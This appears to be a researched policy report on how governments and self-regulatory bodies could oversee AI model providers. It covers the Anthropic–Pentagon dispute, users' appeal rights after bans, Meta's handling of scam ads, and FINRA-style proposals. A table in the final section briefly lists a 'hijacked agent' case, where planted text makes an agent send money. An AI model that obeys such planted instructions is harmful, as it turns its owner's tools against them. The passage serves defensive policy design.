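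The June 12 order also seemed to conflict with an executive order from earlier that month, in which the president had set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June 12 order the preclearance regime that the president had disclaimed. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that the US now has de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models may reasonably feel unable to decline a voluntary test.

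In the government's defense, a usage policy is of little help if a model's own safeguards fail, and an agency that waits for proof of harm may act too late. But officials published no standard that would let other developers predict when they might face similar action. Just Security notes that the department's reason for singling out Anthropic was unclear, and that some people suspected a link to the company's dispute with the military.

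### When the government wants a looser policy

That dispute began over Anthropic's usage policy. The defense department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude under a special version of the policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop the restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

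Anthropic could not police either restriction the way it polices ordinary customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the company had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The department was therefore disputing a contractual promise rather than refusals or bans.

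On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

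Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after the label was finalized, a senior official had told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin considered this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also said that the department could lawfully stop buying from Anthropic.

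Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a different procurement law, which sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25, that court upheld the exclusion 2–1. The majority found that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

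On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request still appeared to be pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case.

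Supporters of the department argue that the military needs to know a tool will be available for any lawful mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's original order did.

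### What triggers an override, and who can contest it

Officials made these overrides after a public scandal, reports of injured users, another company's findings or a failed contract negotiation, rather than after a routine inspection like the CFTC's reviews of exchanges. Anthropic and OpenAI could wrongly dismiss thousands of fraud alerts without causing any of those four events, provided the victims never learned which model the scammers had used.

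The right to contest an override mostly belongs to whoever the government acted against. OpenAI can defend itself in each state's courts and appeal if it loses. A company excluded under the procurement law that the Washington court considered has 60 days from the notice to petition that court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Companies have much less legal protection against export controls. Congress exempted decisions under the main export control statute from the ordinary law on challenging agencies, so a company usually can't sue on the ground that a decision was arbitrary. It can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the department exceeded its powers, but these claims are harder to win. Anthropic got its models back before any court had ruled on the order. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) attributes this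 result, and the outcome of similar pressure on OpenAI, to informal negotiations. A smaller developer with less access to the White House might have waited longer.

Customers had even fewer options. The order was addressed to Anthropic. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 in June had broken no rule and received no notice. It could complain to the government or switch to another model.

### Can a banned user get a ban reversed?

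No US agency has a general power to reverse bans by Anthropic or OpenAI, so someone they ban in the US cannot appeal to a regulator the way a disciplined broker can appeal to the SEC.

Robinhood's customers are a closer comparison than disciplined brokers. A customer whose account Robinhood closes can't appeal to the SEC either, but can take a claim against the company to FINRA arbitration, where an outsider hears both sides. The customer may well lose, since the contract gives Robinhood broad discretion.

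A banned AI user could sue for breach of contract. The user would have to overcome terms that let the provider close accounts on suspicion, and would probably spend more on lawyers than the subscription was worth. A business that lost its income along with its API account has more reason to sue. US courts have repeatedly dismissed suits by people banned from social media, often under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services' decisions about users' content. It is less clear how far that law protects a company whose own model writes the replies.

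Constitutional rights to free speech and fair process don't help against a private company acting on its own. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bind YouTube, even though it hosts public debate. These rights can help if officials force a company to cut someone off. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed that a New York regulator had illegally pressured insurers to drop the gun-rights group. A user who could show that an agency had coerced a provider into banning them might therefore have a case against the officials.

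Governments with enough leverage over companies can push them to take customers back. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Small Business Administration to require lenders in its loan guarantee program to try to find and reinstate customers they had dropped for political or religious reasons. The agency could require this because the lenders want its guarantees, but it has no such leverage over a company that sells chatbot subscriptions.

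The EU gives users more recourse. Under the Digital Services Act, a user of an online platform can take a dispute over removed content or a closed account to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform normally pays the fees. According to the European Commission, in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

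That is about five times the share of appeals that Anthropic granted in the first half of 2026, but the two figures aren't comparable. People who take a case to an outside body have usually lost an internal appeal and still believe they are right. Some bodies also rule for the user automatically if the platform doesn't send them the evidence. Even so, the figure suggests that outside reviewers can find many mistakes that a company's own process leaves uncorrected.

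The system has two drawbacks for people banned by AI companies. Its rulings are not binding, so a platform can refuse to restore the account, although the user may still go to court. Users also have a right to use the system only against services that make their content public, so most banned users probably would not qualify, though someone banned over a page they had published through a chatbot might.

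European data protection law may help some banned users. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and it generally entitles that person to have a human reconsider. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud. It found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions, and it ordered the company to explain how it had made them. A freelance programmer who lost most of their income because of an automated ban could make a similar argument, but a person who used Claude to plan holidays would struggle to show that the loss was serious enough.

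## Does the threat of government action make private enforcers stricter?

Regulators have seldom overridden how AI companies handle fraud, but companies might still enforce their rules more strictly because regulators could step in. Economists have worked out when such a threat should succeed. Nobody has measured its effect on model providers, so the best evidence comes from exchanges and from Meta, whose internal documents record how it weighed fines against income from scam ads.

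### When to put pressure on a gatekeeper

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. Accountants are a typical example, because a dishonest company needs one to approve its books.

Kraakman argued that this kind of liability makes sense under four conditions: penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter enough of them, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to turn them away, the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and the wrongdoers can't easily find a more lenient gatekeeper. Scammers in Cambodia have little to fear from US penalties, so the first condition seems to hold for model providers. The fourth is much less clear, because scammers might easily switch to another model.

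According to the theory of responsive regulation, which dates from the early 1990s, a regulator should start with persuasion and, if the company doesn't cooperate, move up to warnings, fines and finally revoking its license. A company that believes the regulator will escalate has a reason to respond to the mild measures. But the regulator needs credible steps between persuasion and revocation, because no major exchange expects to lose its registration over a few badly handled complaints.

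### Why a member-run body enforces too little

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modeled an SRO that serves the interests of its members, such as brokers. The members invest customers' money. The events happen in this order:

1. The SRO decides how often to investigate its members and how to punish cheats.
2. The government sees what the SRO has chosen and decides how many investigations to add.
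3. Customers and members agree on fees, or customers take their money elsewhere.
4. Each investment does well or badly. Only the member knows which, so a dishonest member can report a bad result and keep the difference.
5. The SRO or the government investigates some of the members who reported bad results and fines those who lied.

Customers can keep a member honest by relying on the fine, which works only if somebody investigates often enough, or by offering a success fee so large that lying isn't worth the risk. The less the SRO investigates, the larger this fee has to be, so members profit from lax enforcement even though nobody in the model ends up cheating. The SRO still investigates sometimes, because customers with good alternatives would leave if the fees got too high.

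The government in the model cares about customers and wants more investigations than the self-regulatory organization (SRO) does. But government investigations cost more, and customers bear the cost, which drives some of them away. The SRO wants to keep those customers, so it investigates just often enough that the government has no reason to add investigations of its own.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) assign numbers to the model in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*. In their main version, an investigation costs the SRO 10 and the government 40. Each can investigate none, 32% or 67% of the bad results that members report.

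| SRO investigates | Government's best response | Members' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | Another 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | None | 11 | 13 |

Without a government, the SRO would choose 32%, which would give members 17 and customers 7. With the government watching, its best choice is 67%, which leaves members with 6 less and customers with 6 more, even though the government never opens a case. An agency that brings few cases may therefore pose a very effective threat or none, and the number of cases alone isn't enough to tell which.

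Van Koten and Ortmann then had 168 people in Prague play the game for money, half as SROs and half as governments. In the last few of ten rounds, about 50% to 60% of the pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. Government players mostly responded sensibly, while SRO players found it harder to anticipate the response. Since the players could read their payoffs from a table, the experiment tested whether people can follow the model's logic but couldn't test whether a real exchange faces payoffs like these.

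An article from the Cato Institute (2003) argues that exchanges have good reasons to be strict even without a threat of government action, because they want more trading and investors trade more where they feel protected. Economists have found that an exchange owned by outside shareholders can, in many circumstances, have more reason to protect customers than one run for its members. Anthropic and OpenAI are not run by their users either, but the argument about investors doesn't apply well to them, because the victims of a romance scam are usually not the model provider's customers.

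### What if the agency cannot see the company's effort?

In the model, the government knows how often the SRO investigates. *Self-regulation and meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) changes this assumption, so that the SRO can announce a strict policy and then quietly do less. The good result then disappears, because the government can't trust the announcement. It plans to do all the investigating that customers need, and the SRO leaves the work to it. Customers get as much enforcement as before but pay more for it. Van Koten's experiments supported this prediction too.

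He suggests a fairly light remedy, which is for the government to check that the SRO does what it announced and penalize it if it doesn't. The CFTC's rule enforcement reviews do this for exchanges, but no comparable inspection would catch a fraud alert that Anthropic or OpenAI wrongly dismissed.

### Two chances to catch a cheat

Suppose a cheat gains 100 by cheating and loses 400 if caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 25%. A company catches 15% of cheats, and an agency working alone would catch 12%. Whether the two together deter cheating depends on how many of the same cheats both would catch.

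| What the agency catches | Chance that at least one catches the cheat | Cheat's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Only cheats the company missed | 27% | −8 |
| Cheats at random, independently of the company | 25.2% | −0.8 |
| Only cheats the company also caught | 15% | 40 |

In the middle row, 85% of cheats get past the company and 88% of those get past the agency, so 74.8% escape both. In the last row, the agency has the same staff and wins the same number of cases, but deters nobody.

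An agency that waits for a company's referrals is in the last row. It may add a heavier penalty, as the CFTC did after Kalshi referred George Santos, but it doesn't make a cheat more likely to get caught. To do that, it needs information the company lacks, such as victims' complaints, banks' reports of suspicious payments or tips from employees. Coordination can help if the two bodies look in different places. According to Global Relay, FINRA and the SEC now schedule their examinations so that they don't both review a firm at the same time, and one may drop an enforcement matter if the other proceeds. The scheduling could widen their coverage, while dropping a matter mainly avoids duplicate work on a case that both already know about.

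The example also assumes that a cheat pays 400 no matter who catches them, which isn't true when a model provider does. If a ban costs a scammer only 10, because opening another account is easy, the average cost of cheating falls from about 101 to 49.5, and cheating becomes clearly profitable. If the provider instead refers every scammer it catches to the agency, and the agency punishes them all, the cost rises back above 100. Kalshi needs the agency's help less, because it could demand four times Santos's gain by itself.

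### Meta's income from scam ads

In November 2025 Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Meta had projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide it. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the Reuters articles.

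Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Of 100 advertisers at that threshold, 95 would be fraudsters and five would be innocent, so Meta was in effect treating one wrongful ban as being as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. Some caution makes sense, since a false alarm could ruin a small shop that depends on its Facebook ads. But Meta was also lenient after it had evidence. One document indicates that a small advertiser could keep advertising until Meta had flagged it for financial fraud at least eight times, and others say that some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes.

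Meta charged advertisers more for their ads if they looked suspicious but fell below 95%. Stone said this was meant to make them less competitive in Meta's ad auctions, and that in tests, scam reports fell and revenue dropped slightly. The idea is sensible in principle, but Meta also earned more from each scam ad it sold.

Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, according to the documents, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that carried the highest legal risk. One document states that this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement over scam ads, and that Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. In October 2024, executives proposed to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that the company concentrate on countries where it feared regulators would act soon. Stone denied that it was company policy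 to act only when forced.

For the first half of 2025, Meta told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

Meta could enforce its ad rules much more effectively with a dedicated team, which cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of its Chinese advertising revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

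Outsiders usually have to guess why a company enforces its rules weakly, but these documents often state the reasons. Reuters chose which ones to report, though, and Stone said they gave a distorted picture. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. Pressure from regulators could explain the decline, but Meta may also have had commercial reasons to reduce scams, since honest advertisers don't want to appear next to them.

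### Japan watches and Taiwan fines

Meta responded very differently to two Asian governments, according to Reuters documents described by Carrier Management (2025). In 2024 it feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Japanese officials were checking Meta's progress by searching its public ad library. Meta's staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam ads that came up. The results soon looked much cleaner, and Japan didn't impose the requirement.

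Stone pointed out that Meta removed those ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so the threat led to some enforcement. But Meta focused on the ads that regulators were likely to find, and its staff wrote of making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". This is close to the problem in van Koten's model, because the Japanese government could see a sign of Meta's effort but not the effort itself.

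Taiwan first told Meta to verify only people who advertised financial products, a limited demand consistent with responsive regulation, and gave the company more time when it asked. When the results were disappointing, Taiwan required verification of all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta estimated that rule-breaking ads brought in about $342 million a year in Taiwan, equal to the fines for 1,900 ads. Its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit there, and the company verified its advertisers before the deadline.

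Taiwan's digital ministry said that investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. The ministry can't credit the fines with the whole drop, because it also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and a website where citizens could report them. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, which fits DeMarzo and colleagues' prediction that an agency rarely has to carry out a credible threat.

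Taiwan's success shifted some of the harm to other countries. When an unverified advertiser could no longer reach Taiwanese users, Meta's systems showed the same ads more often elsewhere. Meta acknowledged in a document that the harm would move along with the revenue.

Universal verification would reduce this displacement, and Meta thought it could introduce it in any country in under six weeks. But it estimated the cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue (roughly $7.9 billion in 2024). Meta decided to accept verification only where the law required it.

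### What American authorities did about Meta

After Reuters's first reports, two US senators asked the SEC and the FTC to investigate Meta, and the US Virgin Islands sued the company. California's Santa Clara County followed in May 2026. On October 22, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. It accuses Meta of helping to create and target the ads while assuring the public that it fought them, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the state Attorney General's Office.

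*Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. Meta estimated in 2024 that it showed users 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Meta can show one ad to thousands of people.

Rhode Island wants Meta to repay consumers and give up its gains as well as pay penalties. If courts agree, the amount a company owed would grow with what it earned, so it could no longer treat fines as a small cost of doing business. Meta's earlier estimate of its legal risk may also be out of date. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case about misleading consumers on privacy. That is more than three years of Meta's income from the riskiest scam ads.

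Section 230 also limits claims over other people's content, and it may protect Meta. Meta is relying on it to fight the Consumer Federation of America, which has brought its own suit over scam ads, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). If Meta wins on that point, much of the threat from private plaintiffs will disappear.

### Do exchanges follow the agency's lead?

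There is little field research on whether FINRA or the exchanges punish more misconduct when the SEC is more active. Van Koten and Ortmann ran their experiment partly because they knew of no good real-world evidence.

A 1996 case supports the theory. The SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq market, and the association agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. But the SEC had to bring the case to get this result, so its unspoken threat evidently hadn't been enough.

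An SRO may also follow the agency when the agency's priorities change. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman announced reforms to give people under investigation a better chance to respond, and FINRA proposed similar changes to its own process, according to Carlton Fields' *An Enforcement Tuneup*. In June 2026 FINRA said it would focus on the right outcome in each case rather than on the number of cases or the size of fines. These changes don't necessarily make FINRA more lenient, so a researcher who counted its fines before and after 2026 could mistake a change of method for a change in strictness.

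### Making companies share the losses

A company is fined only if an agency notices a failure and brings a case. If the company has to repay victims, every successful scam costs it money. Governments differ on which companies have to repay them.

| Jurisdiction | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The victim's bank and the bank that received the money, half each | For most bank transfers that scammers trick people into making, up to £85,000 |
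| Australia | Banks, phone companies and digital platforms, once the government designates them | If the company failed in its duties to prevent scams |
| EU | Online platforms, which compensate banks that have refunded victims | If someone told the platform about the scam and it left the material up |

The British rules, which took effect in October 2024, are the only ones of the three with a useful record. In the first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost in cases the rules covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. That was a clear improvement. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that the number of such scams fell by about 8% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, but total losses rose by about 12%. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how the rules affected the amount of fraud.

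Most of these scams begin online, but in Britain the banks pay for them rather than the platforms. The EU's approach, which lawmakers agreed on in November 2025, puts more pressure on the platform that displayed the scam, but only after someone has alerted it. Platforms therefore have a reason to act on reports but less reason to search for scams themselves. It is too early to judge the results in either the EU or Australia.

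Meta took the prospect of being liable for scam losses seriously. In one internal analysis, it estimated that liability rules in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, about nine times the fines it was expecting.

Liability can also make companies too strict. In 2018 Congress made websites liable for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, including ads from people looking for a date. A model provider that had to pay for every scam it missed, but not for banning innocent customers, would have a similar reason to ban people on weak evidence. *The New Gatekeepers*, by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, warns that badly designed rules of this kind create "unaccountable authority". A right to appeal to someone outside the company would reduce that danger.

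### Would a threat work on model providers?

Meta and model providers have different incentives. Meta makes nearly all its money from ads, and scammers buy them. Someone who runs a romance scam on a $20 monthly chatbot subscription brings in so little that OpenAI has almost no financial reason to keep them. Business customers can bring in much more. The Chinese studio with 4,700 AI dating personas must have used a great deal of Claude, and a reseller may pay for hundreds of people at once. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how much it earned from accounts it later banned, which would be the most useful figure for judging how strong the temptation is to keep such customers.

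Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in half a year, though no US agency required it to, so model providers have other motives for enforcement. But most of those accounts may have been worth little to the company. A better test would be how quickly it cuts off a large, profitable customer when the evidence is strong but incomplete.

Concern for its reputation gives a provider some reason to be strict, especially if it sells to banks or hospitals, but fraud victims seldom learn which model wrote the messages. Private policing may even weaken the effect of reputation. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that a self-regulatory organization's investigations can partly replace the punishment customers would otherwise inflict by taking their business elsewhere, and can leave those customers worse off.

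The greatest limit on what a government threat can achieve is probably that users can go elsewhere. If the threat makes only OpenAI stricter, scammers can move to another provider, and if it makes every provider stricter, they can turn to open-weight models.

Offenders who move have to set up new accounts or their own hardware, though, and they may have to settle for a weaker model. Each move also gives another company a chance to notice them. In Taiwan, Meta's systems automatically moved the scam ads to other countries, whereas banned AI users have to move themselves. Some will give up, particularly those with little money or skill, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many.

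Governments may therefore prevent more fraud by threatening the companies that scammers can't easily replace, such as the platform that shows the ad or the bank that receives the money. These companies can stop a scam whichever model wrote it. Brokers play the same role in trading. A customer can swap Claude for an open-weight model in an afternoon, but the agent still needs a broker to send its orders to an exchange, and every US broker that could take the customer's business is regulated by the SEC and FINRA.

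## Should AI companies have a self-regulatory body like FINRA?

Almost every US broker that deals with the public must belong to FINRA. In 2026 a law student, Google and the Treasury Secretary backed a similar body for AI companies, but nobody had created one by early December. The proposals deal mainly with testing models before release, not with what customers and their agents do afterwards.

### From a student's article to a stalled order

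Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026) that AI companies skimp on safety because each fears losing customers to less careful rivals. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety commitment on new models and cited its competitors as a reason. Thomas proposed a self-regulatory body with compulsory membership, which would hold every company to the same standard. Congress could exempt the companies from antitrust law when they agreed on that standard.

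In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. Google's used the FINRA structure under the name "FARO", according to Thomas. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body of this kind and told Axios he wanted it working before the end of the year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the US.

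Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms would both help set the safety standards, according to Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It was unclear which tests the body would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

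The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization (SRO), according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Work on the order had reportedly stalled by August 28, when *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the White House as still undecided.

Instead, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House on September 29. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre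 expansion*). The accord lacks the most important part of FINRA's structure, a supervising agency that could punish a company for breaking its promises.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that would give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). No order or statute appears to have created a FINRA-style body by early December.

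### How Thomas's version would work

In July, Thomas published a more detailed design that changed several parts of his April proposal.

| Feature | April proposal | July proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Companies above limits that could include computing, revenue and research spending | Companies with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Industry's board seats | One for each member company | Elected by the members, and fewer than the independent seats |
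| Supervising agency | A new one | An expanded part of the Commerce Department's AI testing center |
| Funding | Fees from AI companies | A charge on companies that supply computing power |
| Who imposes the heaviest sanctions | Mainly the SRO | Mainly the agency |

The threshold is 10²⁶ basic calculations used to train a model. A chip that does a thousand trillion calculations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. Only a handful of models on the market were that large in July. The agency would control the threshold, because members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. The agency could eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

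On Thomas's board, independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. An independent candidate for Thomas's board would need separate majorities of the industry members and the sitting independent members, and the agency could veto the choice. Only the board could remove a member, which would make it harder for a president to replace members who reached unwelcome decisions.

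The SRO's technical staff would draft rules, which the agency would have to approve before they took effect. The agency could also request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to keep the SRO working, since companies would rather write a rule themselves than have the government do it.

Separate enforcement staff would examine how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if a company used them only internally. If examiners found a violation and the company disputed it, the two sides would try to agree on a remedy. A formal decision would follow only if they could not agree, and the company could appeal that decision to the SRO's board, then to the agency, then to a federal court. The SRO could order extra testing or stricter monitoring, while the agency would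 handle violations serious enough to warrant a large fine or taking a model off the market.

Thomas estimates that an SRO would spend about $1 million a year on each AI engineer, so a staff of 200 would cost about $200 million a year. Split among a dozen members, that is roughly $17 million each, and a company paying such a large share could pressure the SRO by threatening to fight its budget. A charge on computing suppliers would spread the cost across all their customers.

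Thomas also expects members to demand strict enforcement against their rivals. They might, but if they all take the same shortcut, they share an interest in not having it punished. The agency's power to act directly is probably the better safeguard, given the evidence that self-regulators work harder when a government can step in.

Thomas suggests that the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Defense Secretary Hegseth considered using that act, among other laws, against Anthropic, so companies might question how voluntary the agreement would be.

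### Why this would not stop a romance scam

Thomas limits his SRO to catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous autonomous behavior. Hassabis's tests have a similar focus. A model could pass all of them and still write effective messages for "Date Bait", because honest customers pay for good translation and persuasive writing.

FINRA's rules cover fraud, money laundering, customer protection and the supervision of employees. The AI proposals are modeled on FINRA's structure but leave out most of the conduct it routinely polices.

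There are reasons to start with catastrophic risks. They could kill many people, and nobody can undo that harm, whereas a bank can refund a scam victim. Fraud is also already illegal. But experts at the Council on Foreign Relations warn that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. They mention jobs, privacy and inequality as neglected concerns, and fraud could easily be another.

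Senator Mark Warner proposed a legislative package in July that would expand federal oversight of AI in financial markets and banking, according to PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda* (2026).

### Analysis: what a body for users' conduct would need

None of these proposals describes a body that would police users and their agents. The design below is inferred from how exchanges, brokers and AI companies already work. The figures marked as assumptions are invented.

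Membership should depend on whether a company lets agents send messages, make payments or place trades for a large number of people, not on how much computing power it uses. A computing power test would include Anthropic and OpenAI but leave out all brokers and any agent platform that runs on other companies' models. Brokers already answer to FINRA, so they should share information with the new body but not have to follow a second set of trading rules.

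**Common categories.** Anthropic counts all types of bans together, and OpenAI's EU figures count warnings as suspensions. Members would need shared definitions before anyone could compare their enforcement or combine their evidence. The categories should also separate cases that need different responses.

| Category | Example | Who holds the main evidence | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate fraud | A dating scam that uses several companies' models | Model providers and banks | Ban the accounts, keep the records, make a referral |
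| Deliberate trading abuse | A customer tells an agent to spoof | Model provider, broker and exchange | Block the orders, make a referral |
| Faulty agent | An agent repeatedly trades with itself | Agent platform and broker | Fix the agent or limit its orders |
| Hijacked agent | Planted text makes an agent send money | Agent platform | Disconnect the tool, restore the owner's control |
| Ban evasion | A banned user returns with a new email address | Model providers | Check identity before deciding on a ban |

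Members would also need a way to connect their records, such as a reference number that stays with an agent's task from the prompt to the payment or order. If an exchange noticed a suspicious burst of cancellations, it could then ask the broker and the model provider about the same task without searching a customer's whole history.

**Shared records of banned users** would help most against scammers who move from one company to another, but they would also spread wrongful bans. Under the two sets of assumptions used earlier, either 93,000 or 840,000 of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 were wrongful. If every member company copied every ban, an innocent person could lose access to all the major models at once.

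Only well-supported cases should go into the shared records. If 1% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans, or 114,000, qualified after human review, and 1% of those were still wrong, the records would include 1,140 innocent users. At ten minutes each, the reviews would keep about 20 people busy for six months. Entries should expire, and a match should lead another company to investigate the user, not ban them automatically.

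**Case notices.** A conduct body could publish notices like Kalshi's on George Santos, but name the person only if they had received a fair hearing. Users could then see what leads to a ban, and researchers could compare penalties.

Roughly 356,000 appeals to Anthropic over closed accounts were unsuccessful or undecided in that half-year. If 2% of those appeals went to an outside panel and each took two hours, the panel would need about 15 full-time reviewers, which looks affordable. The panel should first hear appeals from businesses that lose their income when they lose API access, and it should be able to order a company to restore an account. But a company should be able to keep an account closed during the appeal if it has evidence that victims are losing money.

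The body could fine a member company for ignoring strong evidence of fraud, but it couldn't fine a scammer who had never agreed to its rules, so it would have to refer that person to an agency. Its inspectors should carry out the random audits of bans suggested earlier and extend them to dismissed alerts, because a company can report impressive totals while banning too many people or ignoring fraud.

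The case for having one new organization do all this is less clear. FINRA and the exchanges already have trading records and expert staff, so they could handle trading abuse if providers and platforms had to supply prompts and tool logs in defined cases. A new body would be more useful for fraud outside the markets, where FINRA has no equivalent.

### Would the largest companies control it?

An AI body might have a dozen members, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000. A few large companies could write rules that suit their own products. They would also employ many of the people best qualified to work for the regulator.

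FINRA's history gives some reason to worry. In 1994 economists reported that dealers on Nasdaq rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices to at least 25 cents. Investors paid for that gap, and the dealers' own association was supposed to police the dealers. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse governing boards, with seats for the public.

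Thomas would rely on an independent majority, whistleblower protections and an assertive agency, and he thinks a dozen companies would be easier to watch than thousands. The Council on Foreign Relations' experts are less satisfied, and compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating firms that took money from the companies whose debt they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. They think only money from outside the industry should fund the work of defining what "safe" means. Thomas's computing charge would reduce any one company's influence, but the money would still come from the industry.

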